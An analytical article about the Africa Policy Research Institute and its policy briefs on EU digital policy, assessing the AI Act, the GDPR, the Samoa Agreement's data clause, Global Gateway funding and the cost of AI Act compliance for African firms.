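# The Africa Policy Research Institute and EU digital policy: the AI Act, the GDPR and Global Gateway

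## The institute and the European policies it addresses

The Africa Policy Research Institute (APRI) is a think tank in Berlin that studies African policy questions and presents African research and positions to policymakers in Germany and the European Union. Olumide Abimbola founded it in 2021 and still directs it. Digital policy was one of its three original subjects. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law on artificial intelligence (AI). By then the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, had applied for almost three years. In December 2021 the EU launched Global Gateway, an investment strategy that pays for data cables, among other things.

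African governments have no vote on any of these measures, but the measures affect African firms, regulators and internet users in many ways. APRI has written little about them, given the size of the subject. Most of what it has published is in two policy briefs, from September 2021 and May 2022, and one article by an invited author. All three predate the final version of the AI law, and APRI appears to have published no paper devoted to that law or to Global Gateway's digital projects.

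### Founding and programmes

In *Vorstellung von APRI*, the launch statement of 29 June 2021, Abimbola (2021) argued that Germany needed an independent Africa institute with roots on both continents. The institute would explain African policymaking to Germany and the EU and offer policy options to Africans. Abimbola announced three programmes, called Economy & Society, Africa's Climate Agenda and Africa's Digital Agenda. The digital programme was to cover e-commerce, digital taxation and Africa's place in the geopolitics of technology. The economic programme was to examine, among other things, how foreign partners could work with African governments "without unnecessarily constraining their policy space," a question that also bears on EU rules.

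Abimbola took a doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology in Halle and then worked on trade and regional integration at the African Development Bank. According to APRI's profile *Olumide Abimbola*, his last post before APRI was at the CONNEX Support Unit, a G7 initiative with funding from the German government and the European Commission. His listed specialisms, which do not include digital policy, are informal economies, trade policy, regional integration and natural resources.

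The institute has grown quickly. APRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists 61 publications and 17 events for the year, and 25 staff, six of them in a new office in Abuja, Nigeria's capital. APRI also started a programme on geopolitics and geoeconomics that year.

The digital programme looks dormant, though its status is harder to establish. The menu of APRI's website still carried the heading "Africa's Digital Agenda" in September 2026. But APRI's *About Us* lists five current programmes, on economy and society, green technology, climate, geopolitics, and minerals, with none on digital policy. The 2024 report had no digital chapter either. That year's digital work included an index of African e-government and an article on AI cooperation among the BRICS group of emerging economies, both from the Economy & Society programme.

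APRI's interest in foreign rule-making continues in other policy areas. In *To find their true leverage, African countries have to read the world*, Sennesael (2026) argued that African governments should track legislation in Washington, Beijing and Brussels while officials are still drafting it. The article is about minerals, but its advice would also suit digital law well.

### Funding

APRI is a small German non-profit limited liability company. It lobbies the federal parliament and government, so it discloses its income in a public register. The German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), APRI's entry in that register, gives figures for 2025 in bands of €10,000. Donations came to about €2.26 million. The Ford Foundation gave a little over €400,000, the Open Society Foundations €320,000, Stiftung Mercator €210,000 and the Robert Bosch Stiftung €140,000. The entry also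 names five smaller donors, but roughly €0.85 million is not attributed to any named donor. Separately, the German government's development agency, GIZ, made three grants totalling about €0.9 million.

No listed grant has digital or AI policy as its purpose. Ford paid for climate research and dialogue in West Africa, Open Society for work on green technology, youth employment and raw materials, and Mercator for a project on the geopolitics of Africa–Europe relations. Ford was already funding climate work before 2025, with $430,000 for the period to December 2023 (*For knowledge generation to inform efforts to balance climate action*, 2022) and a further $700,000 to March 2027 (*Core support for Climate Action research and engagement with policymakers*, 2024). Think tanks tend to write about what funders will pay for, which may be why APRI's digital output stopped growing after 2022.

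The largest of the three grants, just under €500,000 from GIZ, is meant to strengthen APRI's role as a leading African voice in German and European debates. GIZ, a German state agency, is therefore paying an institute to influence German policy, among other things. APRI also reported lobbying costs of between €170,000 and €180,000 for 2025, and a single legislative aim: that Germany, and through it the EU, should treat Africa policy as foreign policy rather than aid. None of this shows that a funder has shaped a text, and APRI's writing on EU digital policy is critical of the EU. APRI itself included the financing of independent African policy research among the panel's questions when it announced its fifth-anniversary debate in *Celebratory Panel Discussion* (2026).

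### Publications and their authors

APRI began by publishing policy briefs, commentaries, short analyses and briefing notes, in which academics explain what their research means for German and EU policymakers. It has since added longer reports and policy papers, interviews and a podcast.

Many of APRI's authors work outside the institute. Rachel Adams wrote the 2022 brief on AI (Adams 2022, in *AI in Africa*). She had presented a policy brief at an APRI webinar some months earlier, and the programme, APRI's *AI in Africa*, listed her as principal researcher at Research ICT Africa, another think tank. Neema Iyer, who founded the civic technology organisation Pollicy in Kampala, wrote the article on EU digital policy (Iyer 2021, in *Europe's Digital Strategy in Africa*). The 2021 brief (Abimbola, Ndzendze and Aggad 2021, in *What is Africa's Digital Agenda?*) had one author from APRI and two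 from outside. One of the two, Faten Aggad, was then advising the African Union's High Representative on relations with the EU.

An argument in an APRI paper is therefore not automatically APRI's position. The 2021 brief comes closest, because the director is its first author. Iyer's article can also reasonably be read as APRI's position, because Omondi (2021) repeated its warning about exporting European regulation in *Annual Report 2021* as something "we" at APRI caution against. Adams's brief came out after that report and is best read as Adams's own view.

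### The GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. Organisations need a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to handle personal data. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, have it corrected or erased. Organisations must report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and regulators can fine the worst offenders up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rule on transfers matters a good deal to African governments. Personal data may flow freely from the EU only to places whose protection the Commission has declared adequate. To send data elsewhere, companies need other safeguards, usually standard contract clauses, which take time and add legal fees, so a government that wants European data-processing work has a reason to write a similar law.

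The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI, so the same technique can be free of duties in a video game but heavily regulated in a hiring tool. General-purpose models, which can serve many uses, have separate rules.

| Category | Examples | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | Outright ban | 2 February 2025 |
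| High risk because of the use | Hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, border control | Risk management, sound data, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk as part of a regulated product | Medical devices, lifts | Largely the same | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | No specific duties | None |
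| General-purpose models | Large language models | Documentation and a copyright policy; safety duties for the most powerful | 2 August 2025 |

The two high-risk dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The first high-risk duties would otherwise have begun six days after the law took effect. A government that copied the high-risk chapter today would be adopting duties that nobody in Europe has yet had to meet. The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people.

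### The Brussels effect

The question behind most of APRI's digital work is whether African countries should copy such laws at all. Discussion of it usually starts with the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. Crum (2025) explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that Bradford traced the effect to the size of the EU's consumer market and the EU's reputation as a regulator. The effect takes two forms.

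In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because one worldwide standard is cheaper than several. This happens only if they cannot easily leave the European market or separate their European business from the rest. In May 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide, so an Outlook user in Lagos could view and delete personal data much as one in Lisbon could. Nigeria did not issue its own data protection regulation until 2019.

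In the de jure form, governments model their own laws on an EU law. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 has the GDPR's main parts: legal grounds for processing, rights for individuals, a data protection regulator, and even the 72-hour limit for reporting breaches. Political scientists would also call this policy transfer, the wider term for one country adopting rules designed in another.

The GDPR is the theory's best example, and Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat its success. Privacy was a familiar problem with established law, whereas the risks of AI are uncertain. AI companies may also want regulation because it helps customers trust their products, and the AI market may not become as concentrated in a few large companies as the internet economy did. Crum expects something closer to "experimentalist governance", in which the EU and governments elsewhere try different rules, learn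 from one another's results and copy selectively.

Crum made this forecast a year after the Act entered into force and did not test it on African cases. The delay to the duties for high-risk AI systems has since made it more plausible. The delay also gives African governments the option to wait and see how the European rules work before borrowing any.

### Global Gateway and the AU–EU partnership

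Besides regulation, the EU brings investment to Africa through Global Gateway, which set out to mobilise up to €300 billion abroad between 2021 and 2027. In February 2022 the EU announced that €150 billion of this would go to an Africa–Europe package. The European Commission describes the funding as a mixture of grants, loans, guarantees and private money, which the EU institutions, member states and public banks are to deliver jointly as "Team Europe". Part of it is for energy, transport, health and education.

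On the digital side, the package supports submarine and land cables, cloud services and data centres. The Medusa cable is to link North Africa with EU countries, with a possible extension to Dakar in Senegal, and the Africa 1 cable is to connect Europe with the continent's east coast. Only 36% of Africans had internet access in 2025, against 74% of people worldwide, according to *Africa's digital edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026). The Commission's package also supports "regulatory frameworks", with data protection among the principles behind them, so the same programme can bring a country both European funding and European rules.

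The EU has recently given this work a more commercial name, the "EU tech business offer", according to Capacity4dev's *EU international digital policy in action*. A Brussels event under that name in May 2026 covered AI. Digital Watch's *EU and Africa deepen cooperation on AI investment and digital infrastructure* lists representatives of the Kenyan, Nigerian, Senegalese, South African and Tanzanian governments among the participants.

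The political framework for these policies is the partnership between the EU and the African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states. The two held their first summit in Cairo in 2000 and agreed a joint strategy in Lisbon in 2007. Their leaders last met in Luanda, Angola, in November 2025. Summit declarations are not legally binding, and officials and experts work out the details. In 2018, for instance, the European and AU Commissions set up a Digital Economy Task Force, which made recommendations on affordable broadband, digital skills, start-ups and online services. Iyer noticed that AU proceedings hardly mentioned this supposedly joint effort.

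The partners also differ in their power to bind their members. The EU can pass a regulation that binds all 27, while the AU, as Iyer points out, works mostly through "soft law" that its members may ignore. The AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, dates from 2014. Only eight countries had ratified it when Iyer wrote in 2021, and it took effect in June 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. In talks about digital rules, the EU therefore has finished law and a budget, while the AU has a strategy that each member state may choose not to carry out.

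### APRI's main texts and events, by date

- 23 September 2021: *What is Africa’s Digital Agenda?*, policy brief by Abimbola and colleagues
- Later in 2021: webinar on African digital strategies, with the University of Johannesburg
- 22 November 2021: *Europe's Digital Strategy in Africa*, article by Iyer
- 1 December 2021: the webinar APRI's *AI in Africa* (2021)
- 30 May 2022: *AI in Africa*, policy brief by Adams
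- 24 January 2024: first event of the "Africa in the World" series, in Berlin
- 2024: policy brief on trade infrastructure and Global Gateway
- 2024: exchanges with the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels
- 8 October 2026: date set for the anniversary panel "Who Writes the Terms Now?"

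## The 2021 digital agenda brief, EU partnerships and Global Gateway

The first of APRI's two digital policy briefs, *What is Africa's Digital Agenda?*, came out in September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Abimbola and colleagues examined what African governments wanted from digital technology and how EU cooperation fitted in. They concluded that a common African agenda was emerging and that governments should agree on it among themselves before adopting one from elsewhere.

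### What African governments wanted

The brief reviews national digital strategies, development plans, laws and sector policies, and calls this review the most comprehensive of its kind. It reports that only a handful of countries had no digital policy. Of the nine countries it describes in some detail, Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Senegal had separate digital strategies. Gambia, Namibia and Gabon had put digital goals into their national development plans, while Ghana and Zambia had spread theirs over several documents.

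A review of this kind shows what governments promise, which may be far from what they fund or finish. Gambia planned to raise daily internet use from 20% of the population to 90% between 2018 and 2021, but had reached only 23.7% by January 2021. Gabon's targets were for 2016. The review also wrongly describes Egypt as the only African country with a national AI strategy. Mauritius had published one in 2018, as Adams noted in APRI's next digital brief.

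Infrastructure was the clearest priority. More than 30 governments had bought 3G networks and more than 20 had built fibre-optic networks and e-government platforms. Nearly every plan also covered e-government, and most mentioned cybersecurity. E-commerce was gaining attention because of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), whose members were about to negotiate common rules for it. Few plans mentioned digital taxes, but Kenya, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe already had them in some form.

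The order of priorities has held up well. In *Africa's Digital Infrastructure Imperative*, Munga (2026) used a tracker of African technology policies run by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and also found that infrastructure was the top priority.

### The case for a common framework

Abimbola and colleagues proposed that each government first draw up its digital agenda with companies and civil society. Governments would then harmonise these agendas across the continent, and foreign states and multinational companies would work within them.

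The main reason was that China, the EU, the United States and Russia offer different digital models. If Kenya took its rules from Brussels and a neighbour took its rules from Beijing, a company trading between the two would face two sets of standards, and the single African market would be harder to build. The brief also predicted that governments would stick to rules they had written themselves, and warned that imported rules could stifle local innovation. Common rules would attract investors who need a market larger than one country, and would stop governments from undercutting one another on digital taxes.

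The point about diverging standards is a good one because it holds even if the European rules are excellent. But it can also support the opposite policy. If most African countries copied the same foreign law, they would have fairly uniform rules without years of negotiation. The reply would have to be that foreign rules fit African conditions badly, which the brief asserts more than it demonstrates.

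The other difficulty is that continental agreements can take years. The AU's Malabo Convention took nine years to come into force, and a government that waits for such an agreement may have no law at all in the meantime.

The trade rules have moved faster. The AU's heads of state adopted the AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade in February 2024 and approved its annexes a year later. The protocol requires states to let data cross borders for digital trade, with exceptions, and to have laws that protect personal data. Africa now has an agreed text of the sort the authors wanted, but it binds only the states that ratify it and needs 22 ratifications to take effect.

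### How EU rules travel

The brief begins its argument about the EU with European interests. The Commission expected the EU's data economy to grow from about €325 billion to €829 billion by 2025, or 5.8% of GDP, so it wanted control over how companies use and move data. In 2020 it also announced that it would promote its approach to digital policy abroad, including in Africa.

According to Abimbola and colleagues, the EU does this through the ordinary instruments of development cooperation, where it has considerable influence because it gives Africa about €20 billion a year in aid. Some are joint initiatives with few legal consequences. Others are treaties, and a government that signs one may have to pass new laws, set up a regulator and pay for both.

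The brief's evidence is a treaty between the EU and the Organisation of African, Caribbean and Pacific States (OACPS), which negotiators had initialled in April 2021. The authors concluded from Article 15, on personal data, that the EU had "de facto introduced a legal obligation" on the African signatories to comply with the GDPR. The brief gives no example of a government that changed a law to obtain or keep aid.

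Erforth reported in a working paper on digital cooperation that some people in Africa see the EU's emphasis on regulation as a hindrance to economic development. This resistance to European rules does not show that a treaty imposes them, and readers can check the short text of Article 15 for any such requirement.

### What Article 15 requires

The parties signed the treaty, now known as the Samoa Agreement, in Apia, Samoa, on 15 November 2023. It covers the EU, its member states and the 79 members of the OACPS, according to Agence Europe's *Signed, Samoa Agreement between EU, its Member States*. It has applied provisionally since January 2024.

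Article 15 of the signed text, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires states to ensure that organisations process personal data fairly and transparently, and collect it only for explicit, specified and legitimate purposes. States must also set up suitable laws, the administrative capacity to carry them out and independent supervisory authorities. The brief was therefore right about the practical burden, because signatories with no data protection law have to write one, and those whose regulator answers to a minister have to make it independent.

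They were also right that the drafters borrowed from the GDPR, but they wrongly traced the text to its preamble. The treaty's definition of "processing" repeats Article 4 of the GDPR almost word for word, and its rule on purposes closely follows Article 5. Both articles are in the binding part of the regulation.

However, the borrowed wording covers only a small part of the GDPR. Article 15 has no 72-hour limit for reporting breaches, no right to have data erased, no fines based on turnover and no restrictions on transfers abroad. It sets no deadline, and its standard is "existing multilateral standards and international legal instruments and practices" rather than the GDPR by name, which leaves room for the Malabo Convention, the AU's own treaty. The convention also calls for independent data protection authorities, so part of the obligation is as much African as European.

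Article 15 is also weaker than some other clauses in the agreement. The parties made respect for human rights an "essential element", and a breach of an essential element can lead to the agreement's suspension, but they did not give Article 15 that status. A government could meet it with a much less demanding law than the GDPR, so "an obligation to have a data protection law" would have been a fairer description than an obligation to comply with the GDPR.

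The brief did not foresee that the treaty's clause would not bind Egypt, Algeria, Morocco or South Africa, four of the continent's largest economies. The North African states have never belonged to the OACPS, and South Africa left in 2022. South Africa was the only country whose data protection framework the brief considered comparable to the EU's, though this overlooked Kenya's 2019 act. The treaty covers most of the continent, but without these four countries it is an awkward basis for continental rules. It was also signed three months before the AU adopted the AfCFTA protocol, so the European commitment came first, which the brief had warned against.

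### The €82.5 million and the D4D Hub

Abimbola and colleagues used an €82.5 million package of six projects under the EU's Pan-African Programme to show how EU money reaches African digital policy. They dated the package to January 2021, but the Commission notice in their reference list is from 21 December 2020. The amounts below are calculated from the percentages in the brief.

| Project | Share | Approximate amount |
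|---|---|---|
| AfCFTA | 38.7% | €32 million |
| Monitoring food security and ecosystems from space | 30.3% | €25 million |
| Managing natural resources with geoscientific data | 9.6% | €8 million |
| Digitalisation and knowledge sharing | 9.6% | €8 million |
| Satellite systems for safer aviation | 6.0% | €5 million |
| Modernising air navigation | 5.4% | €4.5 million |

The €8 million for digitalisation equals the sum that the EU pledged to the Digital for Development (D4D) Hub, so it paid for "knowledge-sharing and structured dialogue" rather than cables or computers. It was about 0.04% of the €20 billion in annual aid. Such a small sum supports Iyer's complaint that Europe mostly exports regulations and soft skills, but it is weak evidence that digital aid gives the EU leverage.

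The largest share went to the AfCFTA, the African-led project that the brief recommends putting first. The brief lists this without comment. The EU could have been helping African governments write their own rules, or paying for a say in them. The brief has no evidence either way, and the question was worth investigating.

The brief criticized the D4D Hub more bluntly, calling it a "unilateral tool" that African countries had not approved. The Hub has since taken a joint name, appearing as the "AU-EU D4D Hub" at the 2023 Transform Africa Summit, a digital policy conference where it ran a session on Global Gateway. According to Transform Africa Summit's *Global Gateway*, the session was to cover how the EU, its member states and European banks could finance digital infrastructure, and where Team Europe could "best add value" to African priorities.

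African participants were thus consulted on their needs, while Europeans presented the funding. The Hub's members are still the Commission and EU governments, with the AU Commission as a partner. Calling this arrangement "unilateral" goes too far, but so does calling it "joint" if that means both sides decide. *Advancing EU–Africa Digital Partnership* (Tafese, 2025) found that European digital work in Africa was fragmented. There is a reasonable case for a body to coordinate that work, but it does not need the AU in its name.

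### Global Gateway: how much money?

In the article, Iyer complained of "minimal investment" in Africa's digital economy compared with China, the United States and Britain. Nine days after APRI published it, the EU launched Global Gateway, which promised far larger sums.

APRI's fullest response to Global Gateway was a brief by Adams in May 2022. Adams welcomed the €150 billion Africa package as "a critical step" in cooperation and urged African governments to use it to provide equal access to digital infrastructure. Her support was conditional on African states keeping their sovereignty over AI governance and basing it on their own constitutions and development priorities. The brief is the last of the six items in the feed for APRI's digital programme, *Africa's Digital Agenda*. APRI returned to Global Gateway in a 2024 policy brief, but that brief was about trade infrastructure.

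Adams was writing three months after the EU announced the package, when there was little to inspect. Some digital projects have since secured finance. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, agreed to lend €100 million for the Medusa cable, and the Commission added a €40 million grant. Other figures were only plans when the EU published them. In February 2022 it announced at least €820 million for Nigeria's digital economy by 2024, about four-fifths of it in loans (€660 million) and the rest in grants (€160 million).

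Wilhelm Emmrich of Germany Trade and Invest, the German government's foreign trade agency, called the headline total misleading, Science|Business reported. Most of the investment was to come from private companies, backed by EU guarantees, and the EU had reallocated its own contribution from existing funds. Under a guarantee, the EU promises to cover part of a lender's losses if a project fails. A small amount of public money can therefore support a much larger loan, and the EU counts the larger figure as "mobilised".

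In May 2025 the European and AU Commissions reviewed the programme. The European Commission's *Global Gateway in Africa*, the official account, counted 99 Team Europe initiatives but still described the €150 billion as money that the EU "will mobilise". Five months later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a Global Gateway forum in Brussels that the EU had already mobilised more than €306 billion worldwide, according to Agence Europe's *Global Gateway Forum, European Commission announces €618 million for energy transition*. *The AU–EU Summit in Luanda*, a commentary from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, also treated the €300 billion as fully committed and Africa's promised share as met.

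The amount of money committed seems to justify Adams's welcome. But the totals count commitments, not finished infrastructure, and they cover every sector. The Lobito Corridor, an export route for Congolese and Zambian raw materials, drew the most attention at the Luanda summit in November 2025. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, described it as the largest European-American investment in Africa. Submarine cables were also among the projects presented, but nobody has published a clear total for what the EU has spent on digital projects in Africa, so the digital part of the promise is almost impossible to audit.

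Nearly five years after the launch, Bômont and Marangio still wrote of the need to turn shared ambitions into practical capabilities. Huawei had already built up to 70% of Africa's 4G base stations by 2021, according to APRI's first brief. *Zeros and wins*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Global Gateway needed a better digital offer to compete with America and China.

### Who chooses, and who benefits?

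Critics have focused more on the programme's purpose than on its size. In *Who Profits from the Global Gateway?* (2024), the non-governmental organisations Counter Balance, Eurodad and Oxfam examined 40 projects around the world. They found that 25 benefited at least one European company, and objected to the use of development money for European commercial interests. Africa Is a Country's *The global gateway to nowhere* (2025) was harsher, describing the programme as a wishlist of projects for European companies, with liberal reforms to enable them.

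Business groups also wanted changes. In EBCAM's *Joint Business Declaration* (2025), issued just before the Luanda summit, they asked for African and European companies to design flagship projects together and for the EU to let consortia with African partners act as project sponsors in key areas. These requests suggest that the rules were keeping at least some African companies out.

The Commission defends the package by saying that Africans help to choose the projects. The European Commission (2023) stated in a factsheet that the package follows Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan, and that the EU identifies activities jointly with the AU Commission, African governments and regional organisations. Wientzek and Nicolay reported in *Global Gateway Summit* that one of the Commission's aims for the 2025 forum was to address its critics. Von der Leyen described the programme there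 as "based on mutual benefits".

Anyone who makes this defence concedes the critics' main finding, since mutual benefit includes benefit to European companies. But the finding is less damaging than the critics suppose, because a European company can make money from a cable that African internet users badly need. Evidence that African governments had asked for one thing and received another would be more damaging.

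In *Navigating partnerships*, an article for APRI, Chitonge (2024) argues that Africa's cooperation with Europe has centred on trade and aid, although African leaders have called for industrialisation since the Lagos Plan of Action in 1980. Chitonge's explanation is that the EU, as the stronger partner, picks the subjects, and that an industrialised Africa would threaten the EU's supply of raw materials. The same complaint is harder to make about digital infrastructure, because APRI's 2021 review found that African governments wanted networks above all, and networks are a large part of what Global Gateway offers.

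The EU has since become more open about its commercial aims. Its International Digital Strategy of June 2025 aimed to link diplomacy, trade, technical support and investment in support of the "tech business offer", according to Teevan, Karaki and Pearson's *EU international digital policy in action*, a case study of Kenya. An article in The European Files, written from the Commission's side, described the task as helping European companies to "open doors" in partner countries. African negotiators may find this easier to deal with than the language of aid, because they can ask a seller for a better price. Five African governments sent representatives to the Brussels event of May 2026, but their attendance does not show they had any say over its agenda.

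Adams's condition has so far been met in law. The AI Act places no duties on African governments as lawmakers, and Article 15 of the Samoa Agreement affects AI only where a system processes personal data. The AU adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. In practice, African governments' control is less secure. A ministry that buys European cloud services with European finance accepts the supplier's terms on security, prices and access to data, and changing supplier later can cost more than the original contract. The Center for Global Development has proposed that every project include technology transfer, local ownership stakes and joint research. African governments would do well to insist on these terms before they sign, while they can still choose another supplier.

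## The 2022 AI brief on the AI Act and the GDPR

APRI's second digital policy brief, *AI in Africa*, appeared in May 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Adams argued that African governments could learn from the EU's attention to human rights and democracy, but that European laws would often fit African countries badly. Most of the brief is about AI in Africa, including facial recognition in Kampala and digital piecework in a Kenyan refugee camp. Its short passages on EU law are the closest APRI has come to a critique of the AI Act. They cover gaps in the Act better than they cover the requirements of European law.

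### Three objections to copying the AI Act

The first objection is that the Act concentrates on individual rights such as privacy and free expression, and does too little for socio-economic rights such as social security. Adams had seen what this could mean in South Africa, where the government hired Cash Paymaster Services in 2012 to pay social grants through a digital ID system. Its parent company, Net1, had access to the data of about 18 million recipients, sold them loans and deducted the repayments from their grants, which left some people with almost nothing.

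The adopted Act would deal with part of this problem. Its high-risk list includes systems that decide who gets a public benefit or a loan. Lawmakers also widened one of the bans in the original proposal to cover AI that exploits people's "social or economic situation" in a way that causes significant harm. But the objection still stands on the size of grants, because the Act regulates how a system works. A government could comply with it fully while paying grants too small to live on.

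The second objection, that the Act's risk model misses slow and widespread harms, has held up best. Adams named the loss of indigenous knowledge, environmental damage and the treatment of click workers, who label data for AI companies at a tiny rate per item and often have to look at violent images. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) explain that the Act handles such harms poorly because it builds on EU product safety law, which measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of an event by its severity. This works much better for a faulty lift than for a practice whose small harms add up over the years.

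The Act covers software that assigns tasks to workers or monitors their performance, so it gives some protection to a delivery rider in Lisbon, but it doesn't protect the Kenyan who labelled the training data. A European company could therefore sell a fully compliant system built on badly paid work in Dadaab, the refugee camp discussed in the brief.

A risk-based law can avoid this gap. According to EY (2026), Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 would require companies to assess the effect on their workforce when AI is likely to affect employment, and to take measures such as retraining. This would help people who lose work to AI, but not necessarily those who label its data.

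The third objection is that European rules depend on data, electricity and computing power that many African countries lack. This is an argument about priorities. A law on credit scoring does not stop anyone from building a data centre, and most countries will eventually need both. One of the Act's data rules would suit African countries well. Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to reflect the setting where people will use it. Adams complained that foreign facial recognition systems misread African faces, and a government with such a rule could reject a system trained mostly on European faces.

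The Act relies on regulators with technical staff and companies that can document their own work. The brief hardly discusses these capacities, which are harder to import than a legal text.

Adams also misdescribed the Act's categories. According to the brief, less risky systems need social impact assessments, riskier ones need independent audits, and high-risk technologies "such as live biometrics" are banned in many circumstances. High-risk systems are actually legal if they meet the Act's requirements, and banned uses are a separate category. One ban stops the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The least risky systems need no assessment, and most providers of high-risk systems certify themselves, as Crum points out. The 2021 proposal already worked this way. The mistake makes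 the Act look stricter than it is, since a reader of the brief would expect an outside auditor to check every hiring tool.

### What the GDPR covers

Adams wrote that the GDPR regulates the processing of Europeans' data "no matter where that processing takes place", but that Kenyan and South African laws apply only to processing inside each country. The three laws actually treat foreign companies as follows.

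| Law | When it covers a company based abroad |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 3 | The company offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there |
| Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019, section 4 | The company processes data about people located in Kenya |
| South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, section 3 | The company uses equipment or other means in South Africa, unless it only passes data through |

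Whether the GDPR applies does not depend on a customer's nationality. It covers a Nairobi shop that advertises to customers in Germany, even if the customer is a Kenyan student in Berlin, but not a Nairobi hotel that checks in a German tourist if the hotel does not market itself in Europe. The law also covers companies established in the EU wherever their users live, so a Berlin company generally has to protect the data of its users in Lagos too.

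The brief is wrong to contrast the GDPR with Kenyan law, which also applies to foreign companies. Kenyan law arguably reaches further than the GDPR, because it applies whether or not a company was targeting Kenyan customers. The brief's description of South African law is more accurate. That law applies to foreign companies that use equipment in the country, much as the EU's 1995 directive did before the GDPR replaced it.

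The brief also says that Kenya requires a copy of all personal data sent abroad to stay in the country. Kenya's act is narrower, allowing the minister to require local processing of certain kinds of data on grounds of the state's strategic interests or the protection of revenue.

### Two objections to the GDPR

Adams's first complaint about the GDPR was that small African companies, such as data start-ups, may be unable to afford the security it requires and so lose access to international markets. This is plausible, but the brief gives no cost figures or examples of companies that had to give up European customers. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and lets companies take the cost into account, so a start-up does not need the same security as a bank. Article 27, which the brief does not mention, imposes a clearer burden. Companies outside the EU that fall under the GDPR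 because of their customers there must usually appoint a representative in the EU, an expense that start-ups based in the EU do not have.

She also complained that the GDPR creates two levels of protection, with Europeans' data safer in Africa than Africans' own. This is imprecise, since the law's protection does not depend on nationality, but the problem is real. A call centre in Accra may have to guard the records of a German company's customers more carefully than those of a local company's customers.

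The obvious remedy for unequal protection would be for the country with the weaker law to strengthen it along the lines of the GDPR. African rules would then be about as strict as Europe's, but they should be lighter if compliance is too expensive for small companies. Adams did not say which complaint matters more, and a government drafting a data protection law would have to decide.

### When the AI Act applies to a Nairobi company

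Article 2 of the AI Act sets its territorial reach. Suppose that a company in Nairobi makes AI software that scores people's creditworthiness.

If the company sells only to Kenyan lenders for use in Kenya, the Act does not apply, even when the borrower is German. The company has to follow only Kenyan law.

If the company sells the software to a German bank, it is placing an AI system on the EU market and the Act applies in full. Credit scoring of individuals is on the high-risk list, so the company will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. It can carry out the conformity assessment itself, but it must register the system in an EU database and appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The bank has its own duties, including assessing how the system affects fundamental rights.

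The company might instead keep the software in Nairobi and send only the scores to a lender in France. The Act still applies, because it covers foreign providers when their system's output is used in the EU, according to *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide for start-ups by the law firm Orrick. Without this rule, European lenders could avoid the Act by having their scoring done abroad.

A harder case would be a Kenyan bank that buys a score for its own use and later forwards it to an office in Paris. Article 2 refers to output that "is used" in the EU, while the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" there. The Nairobi company might be responsible for a use it never planned under the first wording, but not under the second. A cautious company would rule out European use in its contracts.

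Adams wrote that laws with extraterritorial application force "African jurisdictions" to comply, though it would be more accurate to say they bind African exporters. A company with no European business can ignore the AI Act unless its own government copies it.

### Where the €400,000 figure comes from

The cost of compliance matters greatly to exporters. In May 2026, the Lawyers Hub, a digital policy organisation in Nairobi, launched a report on AI cooperation between Africa and Europe, with support from the French development agency, AFD. According to iAfrica (2026), the report put the initial cost of complying with the AI Act at €193,000 to €330,000, rising above €400,000 with annual maintenance.

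The same numbers appear in the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, researched in 2020. They come largely from interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert of the electronics company Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. The researchers then presented the estimates at a workshop, where six of the eleven respondents judged them the most realistic. Most of the cost is for a quality management system, a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and checking its products.

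| Cost for one product | No quality management system | Existing system to upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Each year | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| First-year total | €264,400–401,450 | €189,150–246,200 |

The round figure of €400,000 began circulating in 2021 through the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* presented it as the most that a typical small or medium-sized business would pay for a high-risk system. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the original study, called the figure too high and said that only companies with no quality management system would bear the full cost. According to a 2021 article on the website of ITIF, another think tank, Commission staff had left quality management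 systems out of the official estimate on the grounds that most AI companies already had one.

That reasoning is less convincing for Africa. A medical device maker probably has a quality management system, but a young software company in Nairobi may well not have one. The European Commission's own study expected the companies without such a system to be small.

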